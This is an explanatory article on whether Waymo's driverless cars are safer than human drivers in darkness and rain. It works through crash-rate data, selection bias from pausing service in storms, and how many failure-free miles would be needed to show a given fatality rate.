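Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same areas and years, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. The 68% figure pools the cities without weighting them by Waymo's mileage, but weighting them changes it only to about 67%.

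Teoh and colleagues also break the crashes down by light and road surface, which makes theirs the most useful public data on this question.

| Share of crashes | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| In the dark | 26 of 64 (41%) | 27% |
| On a wet road | 2 of 64 (3%) | 5% |

They had no data on miles driven in each condition, so they warn that these shares do not show the relative likelihood of crashing. A larger share of crashes in the dark could mean that Waymo's cars do worse at night or that they drive more at night. The next table shows how the answer depends on Waymo's mileage in the dark, assuming that human drivers do 25% of their driving in the dark.

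| Assumed share of Waymo's miles in the dark | Waymo's crash rate in the dark | Waymo's crash rate in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% below human | 75% below human |
| 25% | 52% below human | 74% below human |
| 40% | 70% below human | 67% below human |

Darkness greatly reduces Waymo's advantage in the first row but not at all in the last. Waymo's crash rate in the dark would match the human rate only if its cars did about 12% of their driving in the dark, or about 18% after allowing for chance in a count of 26. Such a small share seems unlikely for a taxi service. The data suggest that Waymo's cars crash less often in the dark than human drivers do, but they can't show whether this advantage is smaller than in daylight.

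For wet roads, a count of two crashes is too small to support even that conclusion. If Waymo did the same share of its driving on wet roads as people did, its crash rate there would be 80% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 98% below. If its share was half as large, the interval would run from 95% below to 44% above. A wet road is also only a rough proxy for rain, since it can stay wet after the rain stops.

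Most of these crashes reveal little about perception. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64. If the proportion was the same at night, the car may have made a mistake in about four of the 26 crashes in the dark. The rest would depend mainly on other drivers, who may be tired or drunk.

Jang compared the mix of crash types in the federal reports with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions, then compared 2021–2024 crashes under several definitions of a serious or police-reportable crash. Under the main definition of driverless, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles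 as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

In Jang's view, the result for turning across another car's path is not directly comparable with Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratio of 1.99 for turning, because the samples and questions differ. The two results seem to conflict, but Abdel-Aty and Ding counted every turn before a crash, including those in which another car may have hit a slow-moving automated car from behind.

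Jang estimated the relative risk of rear-end crashes without mileage data, using a method that could help in studying the effects of light and weather. The number of times a fleet's cars are hit from behind roughly measures how much the fleet is on the road. Dividing the number of times its cars hit another from behind by that number therefore gives a relative measure of risk. The ratio was 0.12 for driverless cars and 1 for human drivers. Abrupt braking by automated cars could distort the ratio by causing more drivers to hit them.

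Researchers could calculate the ratio separately for dark and wet roads. Teoh and colleagues' data contain only 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes for Waymo, too few to split by lighting and weather, but later years would add more. Jang does not report crash types by light or rain. The language model's lighting labels could be checked against the federal forms for only 40% of incidents, and the two matched in 86% of those.

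Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, describes the reports of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and explicitly makes no safety claims.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for more companies, but calculating rates for darkness or rain would also require mileage by light and rainfall. Companies already know when and where their cars drive, so they could work this out from sunset times and weather radar records. Getting equally detailed mileage for human drivers would be harder.

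### The weather in which a fleet does not drive

Waymo pauses its service before some storms, so its crash record covers only the weather in which it chose to drive. The following invented figures show how misleading such a record could be.

| Weather | Share of human miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Light rain | 4% | 6 | 3 |
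| Heavy rain | 1% | 12 | 30, if the cars drove |

If the company withdraws its cars from heavy rain, they have 3 crashes per million miles in rain. Human drivers average 7.2, because they also drive in heavy rain. The company could truthfully report 58% fewer crashes per mile in rain, even though its cars would crash 2.5 times as often as human drivers if both drove in heavy rain.

The comparison favours the robotaxis because it leaves out their worst miles but keeps those of human drivers. Comparing only the hours when both were on the road would remove those human miles too. That would give a fair result for light rain, 50% fewer crashes, but no evidence about heavy rain.

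Selection affects the overall crash rate much less. In this example, leaving out heavy rain lowers the human average only from 4.16 to 4.08 crashes per million miles. Leaving out a few stormy days can't explain why Waymo's overall rate is 68% below the human one, though it could easily distort a claim about rain.

Suspending service during storms may still be the safest choice for the company's passengers if they stay home. If they travel in human-driven cars instead, they still face the storm's risks, and any crashes they have are counted in the human crash record.

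### How many rainy miles would be enough?

A clean record in rain would also need to cover a long distance. Suppose a car fails with probability F in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n, which is close to e^(−nF) when F is small. That chance drops to 5% when nF is about 3, so after n miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

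Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. The 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is therefore 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the comparison were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the absence of fatal crashes was weak evidence about the risk of death.

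In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

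Proving the same for rain requires 275 million miles in rain. If 5% of the fleet's miles are rainy, it must drive:

275 million ÷ 0.05 = 5.5 billion miles

Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need about 26 more years to reach 5.5 billion, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. If heavy rain made up 0.5% of the miles, a fleet would need to drive 55 billion miles to cover it. To cover darkness, a fleet that did 40% of its driving at night would need about 690 million.

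This calculation uses the average human death rate as the standard for rain. If people died twice as often per mile in rain, showing that the fleet matched them would take half the distance. But a single death involving the fleet would raise the required distance in rain from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles in all conditions together, which becomes about 220 billion if only rainy miles count.

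Less severe outcomes are more common, so researchers can measure them sooner. The table uses Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes and Kalra and Paddock's national figures for the rest.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Total miles if 5% are rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 5.5 billion |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 23 | 13 million | 260 million |
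| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 million |

Any real fleet will have some minor crashes, but a large safety advantage can still show up quickly. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, if Waymo's cars had half that rate in rain, about 3 million rainy miles would probably be enough to show that they did better than people. Accumulating those would take about 63 million miles of driving in all, and Waymo has driven more than four times that distance. The main obstacle to comparing injury crashes in ordinary rain may therefore now be a lack of data broken down by weather, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, rather than a shortage of miles.

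A low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low death rate. About half of the injury crashes that Waymo lists by type are front-to-rear collisions, many of which happen because another driver fails to stop. Collisions with unlit pedestrians are much rarer but much more likely to be fatal. A fleet could improve its overall injury rate and still be poor at detecting pedestrians in the dark, so researchers should count night-time pedestrian crashes separately, even though reliable results will take longer.

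All of these calculations also assume that the cars and their use stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo updates its software often and changes where and when its cars drive. An update that changes perception in rain, for better or worse, makes the earlier rainy miles a poor guide to the new version. A rule that pauses service earlier changes which kinds of rain the record covers. Strictly, the count of failure-free miles should start again after each major change, which makes it even harder to prove anything about deaths in rain.
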